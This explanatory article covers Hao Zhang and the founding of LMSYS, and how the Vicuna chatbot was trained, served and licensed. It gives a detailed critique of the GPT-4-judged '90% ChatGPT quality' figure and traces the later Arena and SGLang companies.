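# Hao Zhang, the founding of LMSYS and the Vicuna chatbot

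## Who founded LMSYS, and what was Hao Zhang's part in it?

A group of university researchers released the chatbot Vicuna on 30 March 2023 under the name LMSYS, short for Large Model Systems. LMSYS began as a collaboration centred on the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a non-profit that develops open-source software for running AI models. Hao Zhang, then a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley, co-founded LMSYS and was one of Vicuna's two corresponding authors. The release became known for the team's claim that Vicuna had "90%* ChatGPT Quality". The announcement, LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), described the evaluation as "fun and non-scientific" in a note to the asterisk.

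### Chatbots and open models in early 2023

A large language model learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Training stores what the model learns in its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. This first stage produces a base model. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may continue with more questions, because a page that opens with a question often continues that way. Developers turn a base model into an assistant by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as conversations where a question gets a useful reply. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than the first stage. According to the Vicuna announcement, training the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA took 135,000 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips that do most AI computation), while fine-tuning it into Vicuna took eight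 GPUs a day.

A university group could afford to make a chatbot if somebody else supplied the base model. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public as an online service on 30 November 2022, but it kept the model's weights private and disclosed little about how it had built the system. The Vicuna team blamed this lack of detail for "hindering research and open-source innovation". Meta, by contrast, released its LLaMA family of base models to researchers in February 2023. LLaMA had open weights, so people outside Meta could download the numbers that make up the model, run it and change it. Open weights can still come with conditions, and the Vicuna team restricted its demo to non-commercial use, citing LLaMA's licence among other terms.

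LLaMA in its raw form was poor at conversation. The Berkeley professor Joseph Gonzalez said in a SuperDataScience podcast interview, *Vicuña, Gorilla, Chatbot Arena and Socially Beneficial LLMs* (2023), that it "embodies a lot of knowledge, but it doesn't really speak". Researchers at Stanford, led by Gonzalez's former adviser Carlos Guestrin, made the first well-known attempt to fix this. They used one of OpenAI's models to generate 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, fine-tuned LLaMA on them, called the result Alpaca and published the training code. Gonzalez recalled that his students at Berkeley "were like, we could do better."

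### A project over spring break

Those students belonged to Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab, which the computer scientist Ion Stoica led and Gonzalez co-directed. They were systems researchers who usually studied how to spread a large computation over many machines without wasting time, memory or money, and several of them had already worked on this problem together. One shared project was Alpa, software that automatically divides the training of a large neural network among GPUs, even a thousand or more. Another was SkyPilot, which runs AI jobs on whichever cloud provider suits them. Wei-Lin Chiang, a doctoral student, had worked on it with a labmate, Woosuk Kwon.

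A third line of work began in the summer of 2022, when a team in the lab set up a demo of its framework for distributing large models. The demo "was ridiculously slow", Zhuohan Li told Balkansky and Reeder in *Building the Future*, a profile from the venture capital firm Sequoia, which was funding two of the lab's projects. Li and Kwon traced the problem to memory management. They fixed it with PagedAttention, which borrowed from the way operating systems handle memory and became the core of vLLM, a program for running language models efficiently. Vicuna was one of the first projects to use vLLM.

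By early 2023, the lab had tools for training models and serving them to the public, and ChatGPT had shown how many people wanted to talk to a chatbot. Gonzalez described Vicuna as a chance to test those tools, and said the systems students who were building them led the effort. He recalled, a little uncertainly, that they did the work during spring break, and called it "kind of a hack over a few days". The main difference from Alpaca was that the students trained Vicuna on real ChatGPT conversations that people had posted on a website called ShareGPT.

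Chiang likewise told Balkansky and Reeder that Vicuna "started out as just a fun project" and that its quality surprised the group. The group then bought the domain lmsys.org to host a blog post and a demo, so on this account the organisation grew up around an existing chatbot. According to Balkansky and Reeder, within two weeks the site had drawn millions of visitors, as well as critics who doubted that the model was as good as its makers thought.

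The announcement lists twelve people, nine as students and three as advisers. The students were Lianmin Zheng and Hao Zhang, the two corresponding authors, and Wei-Lin Chiang, Ying Sheng, Zhuohan Li, Zi Lin, Zhanghao Wu, Yonghao Zhuang and Siyuan Zhuang. The advisers were Gonzalez, Stoica and Eric P. Xing. The team gave its universities as UC Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, UC San Diego and MBZUAI, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, but did not say who belonged to which. Balkansky and Reeder put Zheng, Sheng, Zhang and Chiang in the Sky lab. Yonghao Zhuang, an undergraduate intern of Zhang's in 2021, went on to a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon. MBZUAI also helped with the cluster of machines behind the demo, for which the team thanked Qirong Ho.

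Accounts differ on which institutions founded LMSYS. Some name Berkeley, UC San Diego and Carnegie Mellon. The LMSYS website adds Stanford and MBZUAI, which matches the list of institutions behind Vicuna. The hosts of the podcast Latent Space, in *In the Arena*, called it a "student club at Berkeley". Accounts probably differ because the arrangement was so informal. In March 2023 LMSYS was a web address, a demo and a group of people used to working together, and it didn't become a legal entity for another year and a half. Its official history names universities but no individual founders.

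### Zhang's career and stated views

The evidence that Zhang was a founder is his own description, which his employers repeat, and his place on the Vicuna byline. On a version of his UC San Diego home page from about 2024, he wrote that he "co-founded and run[s] the non-profit LMSYS Org". The Vicuna announcement lists him and Zheng as corresponding authors. Corresponding authors have often led the work, but the announcement does not specify which of the twelve authors collected the data, ran the training or devised the evaluation. Later profiles also differ on whom to credit. Gonzalez spoke of "my students", and press coverage of Chiang tends to present Vicuna as Chiang's.

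Zhang had already finished his doctorate when he worked on Vicuna, though he was listed under the heading for students. He took a master's degree at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and in 2014 began a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, with Xing as his adviser. From 2016 he was on leave to work at the machine-learning start-up Petuum, where he was director of scalable machine learning. He completed the doctorate in 2020, left Petuum in 2021 and moved to Berkeley as a postdoctoral researcher under Stoica. Two of Vicuna's three advisers, Xing and Stoica, had therefore supervised him, and he had taken on another member of the team as an intern. He was probably a link between the Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon sides of the project, though this is an inference from the dates.

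Zhang moved to UC San Diego after Vicuna, in July 2023, according to the news page of his research group, Hao AI Lab. He became an assistant professor in the university's data science institute, with an affiliation in computer science. The same year he co-founded LMNet.ai, which "joined forces" with the data company Snowflake in November 2023, according to NVIDIA's speaker biography, *Hao Zhang*. Since then he has also worked as a software engineer at Snowflake. *HDSI Assistant Professor Hao Zhang Receives Google Junior Faculty Award* (Bruch, 2025) reports that Google gave him one of its first junior faculty awards in machine learning and systems. In February 2026 he received a Sloan Research Fellowship, a prize for early-career scientists.

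Zhang's stated aim, on his home page and his lab's, is to "democratize the access of large models" by building open models, algorithms and systems. In October 2023 he gave a seminar at Imperial College London called "How to train your Vicuna". Imperial I-X's abstract for the talk opens with the observation that since Meta released the LLaMA weights, open-source development had been "seeing rapid progress almost every day". Most of the rest concerns engineering. Zhang and his colleagues were running more than twenty public chatbots on a limited number of GPUs donated by universities, and he proposed to explain two techniques that made this possible. One was vLLM's paged memory scheme. The other, from a system called AlpaServe, splits models across GPUs so that several models can share the same hardware and handle bursts of traffic to any one of them. This suggests that Zhang thought access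 to large models depended on the cost of running them as well as on the release of weights.

Zhang has mostly written about evaluation with others. The Vicuna announcement, which he signed as corresponding author, says that grading chatbots with GPT-4 was "not yet a rigorous approach" and that designing a proper evaluation system remained an open question. A few months later he co-wrote *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 8)* with Zheng, Chiang and one other author. The post ranked chatbots by three measures: a rating computed from 42,000 anonymous user votes, a score that GPT-4 assigned on a new set of multi-turn questions called MT-bench, and a score on MMLU, an established multiple-choice exam. At Imperial he spoke of judging models "in the wild", meaning by the votes of people using them for their own purposes. His approach has moved consistently from the single number of March 2023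 towards several measures, including human votes. The sources consulted contain no statement by Zhang on risks from AI.

### From a shared name to a non-profit and two companies

LMSYS became a legally registered non-profit in September 2024, with the aim of supporting young research and open-source projects until they could stand on their own. Its most successful project was Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. The group had started it in spring 2023 in response to Vicuna's critics, and by 2024 it had more than a million users a month. On 20 September 2024 it moved from lmsys.org to its own site. By then, Chiang and Anastasios Angelopoulos, a statistician who had joined the project a couple of months after its launch, were separating it from LMSYS entirely. LMSYS now lists it as "graduated".

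The Arena became a company in April 2025. A profile by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, *年入1亿美元！两个90后伯克利室友，搞出最赚钱的AI生意* (2026), names its founders as Angelopoulos, the chief executive; Chiang, the chief technology officer; and Stoica, who had advised the project until then. Zhang is not among them. Within weeks, investors put in $100 million at a valuation of $600 million. In January 2026 the company raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, Roof and Drew reported for The Information in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. It also shortened its name from LMArena to Arena that month. A third round in October 2026 raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) and, in Chinese, IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

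The money comes from a service that Arena launched in September 2025, which sells AI developers and other businesses detailed evaluations based on its users' feedback. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, an article for The Next Web, that annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026. In 2024, when the Arena ran on donations and free computing credits, Angelopoulos told Balkansky and Reeder that "our only incentive is to do the best possible science", and the team hesitated to accept anything beyond credits from the companies whose models it ranked. Some of those companies may now be its customers. The old argument for the Arena's neutrality, that it earned nothing from its data, no longer applies, though this does not show that the rankings favour those companies.

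A second company came out of SGLang, software for running language models quickly on many GPUs, which Zheng, Sheng and their colleagues introduced in January 2024. The Sky lab had worked on the same kind of problem before Vicuna. According to a Chinese profile, 凤凰网's *盛颖创办RadixArk，江西女生撑起25亿估值* (2026), Sheng later took SGLang to Databricks and then to Elon Musk's company xAI, which she joined to promote its use. She left xAI in July 2025, two months before her first year's shares were due, because SGLang's users needed more than she could do part-time. She founded RadixArk with Banghua Zhu, a researcher who had come from NVIDIA, to build commercial products on SGLang. RadixArk announced $100 million in seed funding in May 2026, and the Wall Street Journal put its value at $400 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, AMD back $100M round for AI tooling startup RadixArk* (2026).

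Unlike the Arena, SGLang stayed with LMSYS, and it now dominates the non-profit's work. Posts about Vicuna and chatbot rankings filled its blog in 2023 and 2024, but by 2025 nearly every post was about SGLang. In November 2026 LMSYS launched a consortium to support the software, with NVIDIA, AMD, Intel, Google, Meta and RadixArk among the members. Version 1.0 followed on 4 December, after more than 150 releases. LMSYS's *Announcing SGLang v1.0* (2026) says that SGLang runs on hundreds of thousands of GPUs and that its developers will now put stability ahead of adding features quickly.

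LMSYS has also begun to fund other people's research. Its fellowship programme, which opened in November 2025, gives doctoral students up to $50,000 towards tuition and fees for work on open-source AI infrastructure. In June, LMSYS (2026) announced the first recipient, Will Lin, a student in Zhang's lab at UC San Diego and the lead developer of a system for generating video quickly.

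## How was Vicuna trained, served and released?

The team collected about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on ShareGPT, using the site's public APIs, which let a program request data directly. The text arrived as HTML, the code that tells a browser how to display a page. The team converted it back to markdown, the simpler notation that chatbots use for headings, lists and code blocks. Without this step, Vicuna would probably have learned to put HTML in its answers. The team also filtered out what LMSYS called "some inappropriate or low-quality samples", but the announcement doesn't give the criteria or the number removed.

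The last step was to cut long conversations into segments. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and can handle only a limited number at once. Alpaca's limit was 512 tokens. The team raised it to 2,048, or roughly 1,500 English words, so that Vicuna could learn from exchanges with several turns. A segment from the middle of a long conversation still lacked the earlier turns, so some of the answers must have referred to text that was missing from the segment.

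ShareGPT conversations had more turns and longer replies than Alpaca's examples. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives statistics for a larger ShareGPT collection that the group used later. Its segments averaged 2.9 turns, with replies averaging 373 tokens, compared with one turn and 65 tokens for Alpaca's examples.

### Learning only the chatbot's side

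During fine-tuning, the model reads a segment and assigns a probability to each token, given the tokens before it. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the actual tokens more probable. The loss is a number that measures how poorly the model predicted them, and training tries to reduce it. Vicuna's training code counted only the chatbot's tokens, using a mask:

L = −Σ m_t log p(x_t | x_<t) / Σ m_t

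Here x_t is the token at position t, x_<t is everything before it, and p is the probability the model gave to x_t. The mask m_t is 1 if the token belongs to the chatbot's reply and 0 if it doesn't.

The documentation for FastChat, the group's software, illustrates the training format with a short exchange. The user writes "Hello!" and the chatbot replies "Hello!" The user then asks "How are you?" and the chatbot answers "I am good." A fixed introduction comes first, labels show who is speaking, and an end marker follows each reply. If every word, punctuation mark and end marker is one token, the first reply has three tokens and the second has five, so the loss is an average over eight tokens. If the model gave each token in the first reply a probability of 0.5 and each token in the second 0.25, the loss would be (3 × 0.69 + 5 × 1.39) / 8, or about 1.13, compared with zero for perfect prediction.

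The model still reads the user's words when it predicts the reply. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, explains that this kind of mask only stops the prompt from being something the model is trained to predict. In his example, a request has 1,000 tokens and its answer has 50. Without a mask, about 95% of the loss would come from the request, and the model would mostly learn to imitate users. Counting the end marker in the loss teaches the model when to stop.

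Version 1.1 of Vicuna, released two weeks after the first version, fixed the loss computation "for better model quality", according to the FastChat documentation, which does not describe the error. The update also changed the marker between turns from three hash signs, which also begin a heading in markdown, to a special token that means only "end". The 90% figure is for the first version, before these changes.

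### Memory, spot machines and the $300 price

Training on longer segments requires much more GPU memory. The GPUs first run the text forward through the network, then work backwards to find how each weight should change. The backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them all takes a lot of memory. Gradient checkpointing stores only some of them and recomputes the rest when needed, which saves memory but requires more computation.

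The team also used FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention, the operation in which a model relates each token to others in the text. The number of pairs grows with the square of the text's length, so a segment four times as long has sixteen times as many pairs. A simple program stores a value for every pair in the GPU's main memory. FlashAttention computes the same function, but it processes the pairs in small blocks in the chip's fastest memory and never stores the full set of values.

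To save money, the team rented "spot" machines, which are spare computers that cloud companies offer at a discount but can take back at short notice. The Berkeley lab's SkyPilot software restarted the training after an interruption and could move it to another zone. According to LMSYS, this cut the cost of training the 13-billion-parameter model from around $1,000 to $300, and the 7-billion-parameter model from $500 to about $140.

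Eight A100 GPUs running for a day make 192 GPU-hours, so $300 works out to about $1.56 per GPU-hour. The undiscounted price would have been about $5.20 per GPU-hour. Training LLaMA-13B had taken 135,000 GPU-hours, about 700 times as many, which would have cost roughly $211,000 at $1.56 an hour. The $300 does not include that earlier training, which Meta had already paid for.

The $300 price also leaves out the ChatGPT answers, which users had already obtained from OpenAI. LMSYS's comparison with Alpaca lists $500 for Alpaca's data and $100 for its training, but only a training cost for Vicuna. LMSYS described its dataset as 40 times larger than Alpaca's. Since Alpaca had 52,000 examples, this must refer to the amount of text. Buying 40 times as much text at Alpaca's price would have cost about $20,000, though using a cheaper OpenAI model could have reduced that considerably. So $300 was a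 believable price for one training run, but not for making a chatbot like Vicuna from nothing.

### Later versions

The group released three more versions within about four months. In the table, B stands for billion parameters.

| Version | Date in 2023 | Base model | Sizes | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | 30 March | LLaMA | 7B, 13B | First release |
| v1.1 | 12 April | LLaMA | 7B, 13B | Corrected loss, new end marker |
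| v1.3 | 22 June | LLaMA | 7B, 13B, 33B | Twice as much ShareGPT data |
| v1.5 | 1 August | Llama 2 | 7B, 13B | New base model, option of longer texts |

Zheng and colleagues reported that the larger dataset had 125,000 conversations after cleaning. These were split into 257,000 sequences, totaling 370 million tokens. The European Open Source AI Index, which records how open AI models are, quotes documentation for v1.3 that put the number of conversations at about 140,000. The published settings were a batch size of 128 (the number of sequences processed before each adjustment of the weights), a learning rate of 2e-5, which kept each adjustment small, and three epochs, or passes through the whole dataset. That makes about 6,000 adjustments. The longest run took around two days on eight A100s.

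Zheng and colleagues also made two smaller training sets to study the effect of the data. One kept only the first turn of each conversation. For the other, they took sequences with at least three turns written by GPT-4, sorted them into 3,000 groups of similar sequences and kept the most central one from each. ShareGPT therefore contained answers from GPT-4 as well as the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, at least by the time the group collected this larger set.

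Version 1.5 moved to Llama 2, Meta's next family of base models. Some of its models could read 16,000 tokens at once because the team rescaled the numbers that mark each token's position in the text. It was the last version, but people still use it. LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card* for the 7B model showed 77,794 downloads in a month in mid-2026, though download counts include automated downloads and are weak evidence of what people do with the model.

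### How FastChat handled a message

A chatbot demo has to pass messages between many users and a few expensive GPUs. FastChat divides this work among three kinds of program: a web server that runs the chat page, model workers that each hold one or more models, and a controller that keeps track of the workers. The code LMSYS later used for Chatbot Arena shows the route a message takes.

The web server runs the message through a moderation filter and replaces any flagged text with a standard notice. It then adds the message to its record of the conversation and asks the controller for a worker that runs the chosen model. Each worker registers with the controller when it starts and regularly signals that it is still running, so the controller can reply with a working address. If no worker is available, the user sees an error.

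Next, the web server puts the conversation so far into the model's prompt format and sends it to the worker. It has to resend the earlier turns each time because the model does not retain them. The worker generates the reply piece by piece and sends each piece back, and the server displays the text as it arrives. When the reply is complete, the server logs the conversation with the time, the model's name and the user's IP address.

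This arrangement let the group add or lose machines without shutting down the site, which suited a project that depended on donated GPUs and spot machines. It also let one page offer many models. According to LMSYS's *FastChat* guide, the software later ran Chatbot Arena, where it served more than 50 models and handled over 6 million requests.

FastChat also contained the training code and the tools for grading chatbots with GPT-4. Its API copied OpenAI's format, so developers could switch a program from ChatGPT to a model on their own machine with little rewriting. Vicuna-13B normally needed about 28 gigabytes of GPU memory, but FastChat could fit it on a 16-gigabyte graphics card by storing the weights less precisely, which made its answers slightly worse.

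FastChat now looks largely unmaintained, although LMSYS had not archived its code repository as of July 2025. The last packaged release, version 0.2.36, dates from 11 February 2024, according to piwheels' *fschat* page. The code changed until at least March 2025, when Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, counted 921 open issues. Snyk's *fschat vulnerabilities* lists four high-severity flaws and one of medium severity in that release. Even so, the French government's software catalogue, in code.gouv.fr's *Package Usage*, recorded about 98,000 downloads in a month in mid-2026 and listed the government's own chatbot arena, ComparIA, as dependent on FastChat.

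### Licences and withheld data

Vicuna's code, weights and data each had different terms. The team released the code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. The weights were harder to release because they were a modified copy of LLaMA's, and Meta's licence restricted who could have the originals.

The team solved this by publishing "delta weights", the differences between Vicuna's numbers and LLaMA's. If a weight was 0.50 in LLaMA and 0.52 in Vicuna, the file contained 0.02. Users had to get LLaMA from Meta and add the two sets of numbers together, which took around 60 gigabytes of ordinary computer memory for the 13B model. According to the FastChat documentation, the group did this "to comply with the LLaMA model license".

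Other people soon posted complete copies of the weights. Lianmin Zheng, writing as lmzheng in *New weights of Vicuna (v1.1) are available*, asked one of them to update to the new version, so the team evidently knew about such copies and was willing to help keep them current. From v1.3 onwards, the team published complete weights itself. That version still used the original LLaMA, and LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* listed it as non-commercial.

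The announcement made the demo subject to LLaMA's licence, OpenAI's terms for data generated by its models, and ShareGPT's privacy practices. OpenAI's terms at the time prohibited using its models' output to develop competing models. The announcement did not explain how the team thought this ban applied to conversations that other people had generated and posted, but it asked readers to report "any potential violation". Version 1.5 came under the Llama 2 Community License, which allows most commercial use. That settled the question of Meta's permission but not OpenAI's, because the training data still came from ChatGPT.

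The team never released its dataset. It provided instructions for cleaning ShareGPT data and a file of dummy conversations for testing the code, so outsiders could repeat the method but not the exact training run. The European Open Source AI Index notes that LLaMA's training data was also only partly documented. The announcement called Vicuna an "open-source chatbot", which was accurate for the code but overstated the openness of the whole system.

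Vicuna's developers withheld the dataset, but other people uploaded their own copies of ShareGPT conversations to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) used two of these copies, downloaded in April and June 2023, the larger called shareGPT92K. The paper argues that by using ShareGPT, users had "willingly consented" to having their conversations collected and shared. But someone who posts a conversation for others to read has not necessarily agreed to its use as training data.

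The legal status of these copies is also unclear. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), an audit of AI training datasets, marked a ShareGPT collection of 77,000 conversations as containing OpenAI output, which it said "may or may not affect commercial viability". *Value Portrait* (2025), a study of the values that language models express, describes its ShareGPT data as Apache 2.0 licensed. Whoever attached that licence could not give away rights that belonged to the users or to OpenAI. The conversations are still in use. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training chatbots, includes a dataset derived from ShareGPT.

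LMSYS was more open with the conversations on its own site. It later told users in its terms of service that it collected their conversations and might publish them. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released a million conversations with 25 models, gathered from 210,000 IP addresses on the Vicuna demo and Chatbot Arena.

### Safety limits

The team acknowledged in its announcement that Vicuna was poor at reasoning and mathematics, and that it might get facts wrong or misidentify itself. The misidentification probably came from the training data, since a model trained on ChatGPT's replies can learn to call itself ChatGPT. The team also said it had not worked on the model enough to guarantee safety or to reduce toxic and biased answers.

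The team used OpenAI's moderation API, a service that checks text for harmful content, to block inappropriate user messages in the demo. It mentioned no such check on Vicuna's replies in the announcement, so the demo could presumably still give an offensive answer to an innocent question. The filter was part of the website, not the model, so people could run the weights on their own machines without it.

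Zi Lin, who helped create Vicuna, later worked with colleagues at UC San Diego on a test of toxicity detection made from real users' messages to an open-source chatbot. Four researchers labelled the messages, and a message counted as toxic if at least three agreed, according to LMSYS's *ToxicChat* (2023). Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *ToxicChat* that detectors trained on existing datasets did poorly on these messages. Most earlier work had used social media posts, which are written very differently from messages to a chatbot.

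## How was the 90% figure calculated?

The 90% figure is Vicuna's total score divided by ChatGPT's on a set of 80 questions. The team had GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, score each pair of answers on a ten-point scale. Vicuna's scores added up to 638 and ChatGPT's to 693, a ratio of 92%. The team reported this as "more than 90%" in the opening paragraph of the announcement and "90%" in the title.

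### The 80 questions

The team created a new question set because it thought the existing ones were too easy. LMSYS explained that leading chatbots did so well on the questions Stanford had used for Alpaca that people found it hard to tell their answers apart. Chatbots might also have seen older test questions during training. The team decided on the categories, had GPT-4 write the questions, and selected ten for each category. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a later comparison of evaluation methods, describes the questions simply as "GPT-4 generated".

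The announcement mentions eight categories, while *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives nine. Both numbers are defensible, because a copy of the evaluation files on Hugging Face has nine labels, but combining the coding and maths questions into one group of ten questions leaves eight categories.

| Label | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 10 | How to manage time better |
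| Knowledge | 10 | How vaccines work, and what herd immunity is |
| Role play | 10 | A pirate captain's speech to the crew |
| Common sense | 10 | How to tell whether a restaurant is popular with locals |
| Fermi (rough estimates) | 10 | How many atoms are in a grain of salt |
| Counterfactual | 10 | What if the Beatles had never formed |
| Coding | 7 | Build a queue from two stacks in Python |
| Maths | 3 | Solve 3x + 10 = 5(x − 2) |
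| Writing | 10 | An apology to a customer for a late order |

Sixty of the 80 questions ask for advice, explanation or invention and have no single right answer, so a fluent, well-organised reply could score highly. Maths had very little weight. If Vicuna had scored 1 and ChatGPT 10 on all three maths questions, the 27-point difference would have accounted for only about four percentage points of the final ratio. No question had a follow-up, so the evaluation did not test the longer conversations for which the team had adapted Alpaca's training code.

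### How GPT-4 scored the answers

The team collected one answer to each question from Vicuna-13B, LLaMA-13B, Alpaca-13B, ChatGPT and Google's chatbot Bard. The ChatGPT and Bard versions are dated 27 March in the files, three days before the announcement. ChatGPT's answers came through OpenAI's API. Bard had no public API, so the instructions suggested entering its answers by hand or finding an unofficial tool.

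LLaMA answered the same questions without having been trained to chat. One answer, about music streaming, was a numbered list in which item after item attributed another decline to streaming. The list broke off in the middle of item 39, presumably because it had reached the 1,024-token limit.

The team had GPT-4 compare Vicuna with one opponent at a time, for a total of 320 comparisons across four opponents. Each prompt contained the question, the opponent's answer labeled "Assistant 1", Vicuna's answer labeled "Assistant 2", and scoring instructions. For most questions, GPT-4 had to rate the "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of details" of both answers and give each an overall score from 1 to 10.

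GPT-4 had to write the two scores on the first line and explain them underneath. Wang and colleagues criticised this order. A model's next token depends only on the text before it, so the explanation came too late to affect the scores.

Coding and maths had their own prompts. For coding, GPT-4 again gave the scores first, and had to consider readability and helpful comments as well as correctness. It could read the code but not run it. For maths, it had to solve the problem itself and check each chatbot's steps before giving the scores. This was a better order, but the team's script looked for the scores on the first line of the reply. If they weren't there, it recorded −1 for both chatbots, with an instruction to correct the scores manually. Someone probably had to do that for the maths questions.

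In the released results, Vicuna's answer was always the second of the two shown to GPT-4. LanguageBind's *Video-LLaVA*, a later project that reused the evaluation folder, has a copy of the four review files, and each file name lists the opponent first and Vicuna second. The web page that displayed the results, which survives as Hugging Face's *Vicuna Evaluation Examples*, labels the second answer "Assistant #2 (Vicuna, our model)". The script made one judgement per question and had no step for repeating the comparison with the answers swapped. The team told GPT-4 not to let the order influence it, but later tests showed that GPT-4 tended to favour the first answer anyway. The fixed order therefore probably lowered Vicuna's score against ChatGPT.

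### The totals

The announcement gives the total scores for each comparison. The averages and percentages below follow from them.

| Opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total | Opponent's average | Vicuna's average | Vicuna's total as a share of opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 | 6.41 | 8.68 | 135% |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 7.29 | 8.80 | 121% |
| Bard | 664 | 655.5 | 8.30 | 8.19 | 99% |
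| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 8.66 | 7.98 | 92% |

ChatGPT's lead of 55 points over 80 questions averages about 0.7 points per question. But the announcement also reports that GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as equal to or better than ChatGPT's on only 45% of the questions, or 36 of the 80. GPT-4 rated ChatGPT's answer higher on the other 44.

The two results are compatible because the ratio depends on the size of each win, while the 45% is the share of questions on which Vicuna won or tied. Suppose ChatGPT scores 9 on each of ten questions, and Vicuna scores 9 on four of them and 8 on the other six. The totals are 90 and 84, a ratio of 93%, although Vicuna matched ChatGPT on only 40% of the questions. If Vicuna had scored 5 instead of 8 on the six it lost, the ratio would fall to 73% with the same share of ties. In the actual results, ChatGPT's average margin on the 44 questions it won was at least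 1.25 points.

The opening paragraph of the announcement uses "more than 90%" for two kinds of measurement. The figure in "more than 90%* quality", which compares Vicuna with ChatGPT and Bard, is a ratio of total scores. In the same sentence, Vicuna is said to outperform LLaMA and Alpaca "in more than 90%* of cases", which is a share of questions. A reader could easily assume that the two figures are on the same scale. Measured by share of questions, Vicuna tied or beat ChatGPT 45% of the time.

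### What the ratio measures

The ratio measures how close GPT-4's scores for the two chatbots were on these 80 questions. It does not mean that Vicuna had 92% of ChatGPT's ability or could do 92% of the same tasks. One reason is that the scale started at 1, so a chatbot that got the lowest score on every question would still have had 80 points, or 12% of ChatGPT's total.

A more serious problem is that GPT-4 scored bad answers generously. The copy of the files on Hugging Face includes reviews from a separate comparison of LLaMA and Alpaca. In those reviews, GPT-4 gave 8 out of 10 to an answer that put the number of text messages sent worldwide at more than 6.3 billion a minute, which is nearly one for every person alive. It also gave 8 to an answer about how many times the Earth has orbited the Sun since life began. That answer multiplied the number of years by 365.25, which gives the number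 of days. If even wrong answers get 8, a chatbot can make many more mistakes than ChatGPT and still have a total within 10% of ChatGPT's.

The scores also depended on the opponent. The code for the results page took Vicuna's answers from a single file for all four comparisons, so the same 80 answers apparently earned 638 points against ChatGPT and 704 against Alpaca. That 66-point difference is larger than the 55-point gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT. Dividing Vicuna's best total by ChatGPT's 693 would give 102%, but the comparison would be unfair because the totals come from different pairings. GPT-4 probably gave Vicuna lower scores when the other answer was stronger, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Vicuna scored slightly higher against Alpaca than against LLaMA, the weaker of the two.

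None of the four comparisons matched LLaMA directly with ChatGPT, but both were compared with Vicuna, so the totals allow an estimate. LLaMA scored 513 to Vicuna's 694, or 74%, and Vicuna scored 92% of ChatGPT's total. Multiplying the two percentages puts LLaMA at about 68% of ChatGPT. The same method gives 76% for Alpaca and 93% for Bard. LMSYS's chart of "relative response quality" shows the same order, with ChatGPT first, Bard and Vicuna almost level, and Alpaca and LLaMA far behind. The team may have calculated the chart this way.

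LLaMA, a base model with no training as an assistant, would already have "68% ChatGPT quality" by this estimate, so Vicuna's 92% is less impressive than it sounds. Fine-tuning took Vicuna about three-quarters of the way from LLaMA's score to ChatGPT's. This is only a rough guide, since dividing LLaMA's 513 directly by ChatGPT's 693 gives 74% instead of 68%.

### The asterisk

The full title of the announcement was "Vicuna: An Open-Source Chatbot Impressing GPT-4 with 90%* ChatGPT Quality". The title identified GPT-4 as the judge, and the asterisk led to a note that called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and added, "Further rigorous evaluation is needed." Anyone who read both could tell that the figure was one model's assessment, but the percentage was easy to repeat without the note.

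The team was less careful in parts of the main text. It described Vicuna's quality as "on par with ChatGPT", which is a stronger claim than 90%. Elsewhere it wrote of "90%* capability", although GPT-4 had only scored answers. It also called GPT-4's rankings "highly consistent" near the start and GPT-4's scores "relatively consistent" further down. The announcement gives no margin of error for any of the results.

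The team gave clearer warnings in the evaluation section, where it wrote that its method was not "rigorous or mature" because language models are prone to hallucinate, or state false things as fact. It also noticed that GPT-4 was "not very good at judging coding/math tasks", but the coding and maths scores still counted towards the totals in the same way as the others. Zheng and colleagues later confirmed the problem with maths, finding that a wrong answer in the prompt could mislead GPT-4 on an elementary problem it could solve by itself.

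The team published the 45% figure and the table of totals alongside its headline claim, and released the questions, prompts and reviews so outsiders could check the calculation and repeat the test. LMSYS later added a note to the announcement referring readers to its longer study of GPT-4 as a judge. In the summer of 2023 it moved the original files to an archive, *vicuna-blog-eval* (2023), and recommended a newer question set and method. The group said it no longer recommended the old evaluation because the method did not address position bias and the questions were "relatively easy".

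## Did the 90% claim survive testing?

Later tests supported the claim as a rough guide to which answers people liked, but not as a measure of ability. By June 2023, votes on Chatbot Arena implied that users would prefer Vicuna to ChatGPT about 40% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. On a standard test of knowledge, Vicuna scored much closer to LLaMA than to ChatGPT.

### How the claim spread

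Some reporters handled the 90% figure carefully. The Decoder, an AI news site, left it out and ran the headline "GPT-4 likes this chatbot almost as much as ChatGPT". It said twice that the team considered its own method "non-scientific". TechBriefly (2023) kept the asterisk in "90%*" and named GPT-4 as the benchmark.

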